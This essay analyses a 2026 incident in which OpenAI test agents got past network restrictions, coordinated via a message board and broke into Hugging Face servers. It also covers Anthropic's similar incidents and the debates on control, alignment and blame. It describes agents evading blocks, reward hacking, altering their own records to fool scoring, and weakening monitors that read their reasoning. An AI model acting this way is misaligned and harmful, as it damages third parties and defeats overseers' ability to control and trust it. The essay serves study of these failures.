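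The responders worked out that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. Agents had gained administrator access to that service the day before and kept it until staff took the service offline on 5 July.

The leaders who handled the July repairs knew less than the June responders. According to OpenAI, they didn't know about the message board or why communication between agents mattered. They treated the problem as a security breach of one service, so they revoked the agents' login details and blocked the known routes. The tests then resumed. METR's earliest transcripts begin at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and OpenAI's log shows that agents reached the public internet about three hours later.

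Over the next few days roughly 1,200 agents found a new message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent found login details that people had left exposed online, and it shared them with the others. On 11 July agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and in under 13 hours they gained administrator-level access to several groups of machines. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions since 9 July. The agents had taken some internal data and copied four private code repositories, but Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models.

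The agents had little to gain from any of this. The test included 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and some tasks were impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. According to METR, agents had already worked out how to produce the secret strings without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing the test and inferred that the scoring program would also check how they got each string, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scoring program made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the strings.

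Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wrote on 16 July that its own AI-assisted monitoring had detected the intrusion and that it had reported the matter to law enforcement, but it didn't yet know whose model was responsible. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests, so they used an open-weight model on their own computers.

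OpenAI's two accounts of 26 August differ by one word on the early warnings. In the technical report, OpenAI writes that, with hindsight, some of them "could have" triggered an earlier response. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it writes "should have". That difference would matter to a court deciding whether the company was negligent. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings.

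### Whether ordinary safeguards would have been enough

Nguyen and colleagues describe the incident as a conventional failure of technical and operational safeguards, for which people can hold a company accountable. They see "no evidence to suggest that these agents could not be controlled". OpenAI's managers set the goals and limits, decided how closely to watch the agents, and resumed the tests. On this reading, talk of rogue agents helps the company because it shifts attention from the managers' decisions to the supposedly mysterious behavior of the machines.

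Much of the record supports LeCun's claim that the incident was preventable. OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The agents also didn't resist much when people cut them off. METR quotes one that, when its access failed, reasoned that it would wait until the service recovered.

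However, an alert can't prevent anything unless somebody acts on it. The people who received the 27 June alarm understood roughly what the agents were doing and still saw no need to stop them. OpenAI's estimate may also partly reflect hindsight, because its researchers had improved their monitoring tools on this same kind of behaviour during the investigation.

OpenAI also repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software that surround its public products, and found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Settings that people choose can therefore have a large effect. But if the number of attackers had fallen in the same proportion, from 700 to 7, Hugging Face would still have had intruders, and one agent had been enough to find the login details and the first way in. The filters that OpenAI uses for customers would have blocked the hacking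 altogether, but they would also have left nothing to measure. A company that wants to know how well its models can hack therefore has to depend on isolation and monitoring.

The repairs of 5 and 6 July are the best evidence against assuming that ordinary safeguards will work. Security staff at a leading AI company found an intrusion, closed the routes they knew about, and lost control again within hours of restarting the tests. The repairs were partial, as Nguyen and colleagues say, because the leaders in charge didn't know that agents had been using the service to work together. The episode shows that people can sincerely believe they have fixed such a problem when they haven't, though it doesn't show that good repairs would have failed.

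The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than Nguyen and colleagues seem to want. Nobody has shown that these agents were uncontrollable, but when OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, nobody had shown that they were controllable either, and agents had already got past its restrictions more than once.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, take a position between security specialists, who mostly blame poor precautions, and safety researchers, who mostly blame the models. They agree with the security specialists that OpenAI took inadequate precautions and that known methods would have prevented this incident. But they deny that companies can keep control of more capable agents just by applying thirty-year-old security practices. They want more research on control, usable tools based on what researchers already know, and changes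 in how companies are run so that staff use these tools.

They also list mistakes in their original essay. They paid too little attention to the dangers of developing and testing a model, as opposed to releasing it. They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as hacking.

Their case for human control relied on the argument that organisations would hand over power slowly, partly for fear of losing customers. The first two admissions weaken that argument. The research model behind the break-in had no customers. OpenAI gave it a computer, tools and days of running time to find out what it could do, and that was enough for it to reach another company's servers.

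They also think events have supported their claim that dangerous behaviour will become visible while it is still fairly harmless. The agents did do limited damage and hid their traces badly, but traces are useful only if someone looks at them. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, concluded from the evidence available in July that OpenAI hadn't known about the break-in until Hugging Face announced one, roughly a week later.

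### Whether the agents' conduct was a failure of alignment

METR's evidence counts against LeCun's claim that the agents did exactly what people had asked of them. The instructions told each agent to use only one particular flaw and warned that it would fail if it used any other approach.

In a sense he was right, though. During training, OpenAI's scoring had sometimes rewarded agents for breaking such rules. One agent, which had to recreate a piece of software without seeing it, got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* treats this as one of the report's main findings. OpenAI also found that agents probed their surroundings in forbidden ways increasingly often during one training run. So the agents broke their instructions and did what the scoring had encouraged.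 People wrote both the instructions and the scoring, but nobody at OpenAI had intended the scoring to encourage rule-breaking.

Many safety researchers think the central question is whether training can teach a model to treat every barrier as part of the task it has to solve. If it can, a company that relies on barriers must keep strengthening them, because its models improve every few months. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* argues that OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as mostly prosaic. That is slightly unfair, because OpenAI concluded, according to CyberScoop, that alignment had failed as much as security had.

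The agents' written reasoning is the strongest evidence for this reading. Agents often noted that Hugging Face was outside their task and that breaking in was unethical, and then joined in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part. One wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on.

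But some agents refused. OpenAI quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Training had evidently produced some reluctance, but in most agents encouragement from the others outweighed it. OpenAI's remedy is to train models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stop when a task is broken. If that works, alignment may be easier than pessimists fear.

At least a fifth of the agents that METR studied also showed interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% did so in small experiments. The purpose was to fool the automatic scoring, and OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. Still, a record altered for that purpose could also mislead a person who relied on it.

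The forecast that such behaviour will become harder to contain goes beyond these facts. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from another think tank, predicts that gaps in alignment and control will likely lead to more significant incidents. One reason, according to Verma (2026) in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, is that people can't contain a loss of control they don't detect. The companies quickly locked down their systems after the summer's incidents, but people's ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do.

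Monitoring shows why she may be right. The software that OpenAI says would have caught the agents reads their written reasoning, and in July the agents wrote that reasoning with remarkable frankness. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. If a later model plans an intrusion without writing the plan down, the same monitor could check only its actions. A safeguard that would have worked in July 2026 may therefore not work on a later model, even if its operators do everything properly.

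### Whether "rogue" is the right word

Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, object to newspapers and some officials saying that AI systems have "gone rogue". They argue that a person who goes rogue understands the plan she was given, questions it and replaces it with her own, and that language models can't do this. On their account, a model extends a "plot" set in motion by its instructions and surroundings. When the plot meets an obstacle, the model looks for a way round it instead of reconsidering whether the plot still makes sense. They conclude that a model therefore can't take responsibility for a plan as its own.

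The description fits the oddest feature of the case, which is that hundreds of agents spent days attacking a company for information they didn't need. A sensible person given an impossible exam question would have said it was impossible and stopped. The description fits the refusals less well, because an agent that called the attack unethical and declined to join seems to have done at least a little of what Archer and Suhendra say it can't do. They could answer that refusing also continues a familiar story, since human writing is full of people who refuse. But if both joining and refusing count as continuing a story, it is hard to see what behaviour could count as evidence against their view.

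Their argument supports Nguyen and colleagues on blame, because a system that can't take responsibility can't reduce its makers' responsibility. But it gives no reason to think the system can be controlled. An agent that can't tell when a task has become absurd needs someone else to notice, and nobody at OpenAI did between 8 and 13 July.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic examined all four in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

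| | OpenAI's agents in July | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the internet | OpenAI had blocked it, and agents got past the block | Open by mistake, because of a misconfiguration |
| What the models had to go on | Their reasoning often noted that the target was real and outside the task | They had been told they were in a simulation, and there was evidence that they weren't |
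| Concealment | Some agents altered records to fool the scoring | Anthropic found no attempt |
| The company's verdict | Misaligned behaviour and missing safeguards | Misaligned behaviour, because the models discounted the evidence and pursued their tasks recklessly |

Human error is easier to find in Anthropic's cases. Somebody connected the test to the internet and told the models that nothing they attacked was real. A human security tester with the same instructions might have done some of the same damage, and most people would blame her employer first. Anthropic could have blamed only the human error, but it also blamed its models for ignoring signs that a careful tester would have checked. That makes its assessment somewhat more credible, although the company was judging its own product.

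These incidents provide little evidence about whether capable agents can defeat a well-built barrier, because the barrier was open. They provide more evidence about alignment, since two companies that train their models separately both found that agents under pressure to finish a task gave too little weight to signs that they should stop. Google may be a third example. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) reports that Google announced on 18 September that Gemini models had unknowingly hacked three companies' systems in May.

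Models don't always go further than they are told to. IAPS contrasts the Hugging Face case with one in which Claude broke out of a sandbox because a simulated user told it to, but did not then hack anyone else.

These disclosures don't show how often such incidents happen. CNAS points out that companies may not report the incidents they find, and quotes an OpenAI employee who told TIME that "related incidents have been happening for a while". According to IAPS, the United States has no federal requirement to report on internal models or incidents. The Next Web adds that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the research model that did most of the work.

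### Who has had to answer

Matthias's argument that nobody is to blame for what nobody could predict is a weak defence of OpenAI. It would have been a fairly good one on 8 May, when an agent first tried to get round its internet restriction to finish a spreadsheet. But by 7 July the company had seen forbidden internet access, an alarm, and agents in control of one of its own services. It couldn't have predicted that they would attack Hugging Face in particular, but it was testing hacking ability, and the obvious harm from such a test is an attack on somebody's computers.

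It is harder to say which people at OpenAI were at fault. The team that saw the agent in May, the staff on call in June and the leaders who oversaw the repairs in July each knew part of what was happening, like the engineers behind Ariane 5. OpenAI has explained its agents' actions in more detail than its managers' decisions, and its report doesn't name the people involved or give their reasons. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* also complains that the report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning.

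Officials may get further. By November, Nguyen and colleagues had listed inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. California has served a subpoena. The FTC confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible breaches of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). The list includes no penalties. Consumer protection law is also poorly suited to an attack whose main victim was another company, and nobody has yet tested in court whether the hosts of such models should pay for damage as the users of dynamite do.

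OpenAI stopped using the research model, paused some training for two weeks in August, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run. It paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model again gained limited internet access. These pauses were expensive, but the company decided when each one began and ended.

Nguyen and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. This doesn't establish that it dismissed them for raising those alarms. But employees who saw something like the message board today would have to consider the dismissals before speaking up, and the company's new procedures depend on their doing so.

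### What would separate the readings

A serious break-in despite well-run safeguards would be strong evidence against the view that these incidents are ordinary failures. Such a case would be hard to recognise, because after any accident investigators can find some precaution that would have prevented it. A defender of ordinary safeguards could therefore blame every failure on bad management. To make that view testable, a company would have to publish its safeguards in advance, including a time limit for stopping an agent, and let outsiders confirm that they were all working when the failure happened.

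The case of 20 September comes closest so far. OpenAI had tightened its restrictions after July, but a model in training still got past them. Monitoring software detected this within minutes, whereas 55 days had passed between the first sighting in May and the end of the hacking test. This improvement supports Kapoor and Narayanan's hope that control can keep pace. But staff were slow to stop the job. In August OpenAI had said that after the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If that rule covered this alert, they missed the limit by about two hours, so the safeguards were not well run. The harm was also too slight for the case to settle anything.

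Experiments could provide better evidence than accidents. An independent team could copy the July test environment, switch on all the safeguards OpenAI now recommends, and count how often agents escape, then repeat the test with each new generation of models. If more capable models escaped less often under the same safeguards, the pessimists would have to explain why. If they escaped more often, or if monitors missed more of the escapes because the models wrote less down, Nguyen and colleagues' reading would apply only to the agents of 2026. METR could not run such a test on the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

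This assessment would also change if an agent tried to deceive its investigators or resisted being cut off. The July agents mostly tried to deceive a scoring program, and they lost their access without much trouble.

Deciding who was at fault would require OpenAI's internal records rather than any of these experiments. Investigators would need to know whether the staff on call on 27 June had heard about the sightings in May, whether they had the authority to stop a test that researchers wanted to finish, and what the people who approved the restart on 7 July had been told. They can subpoena those records and understand them without a theory of machine intelligence.
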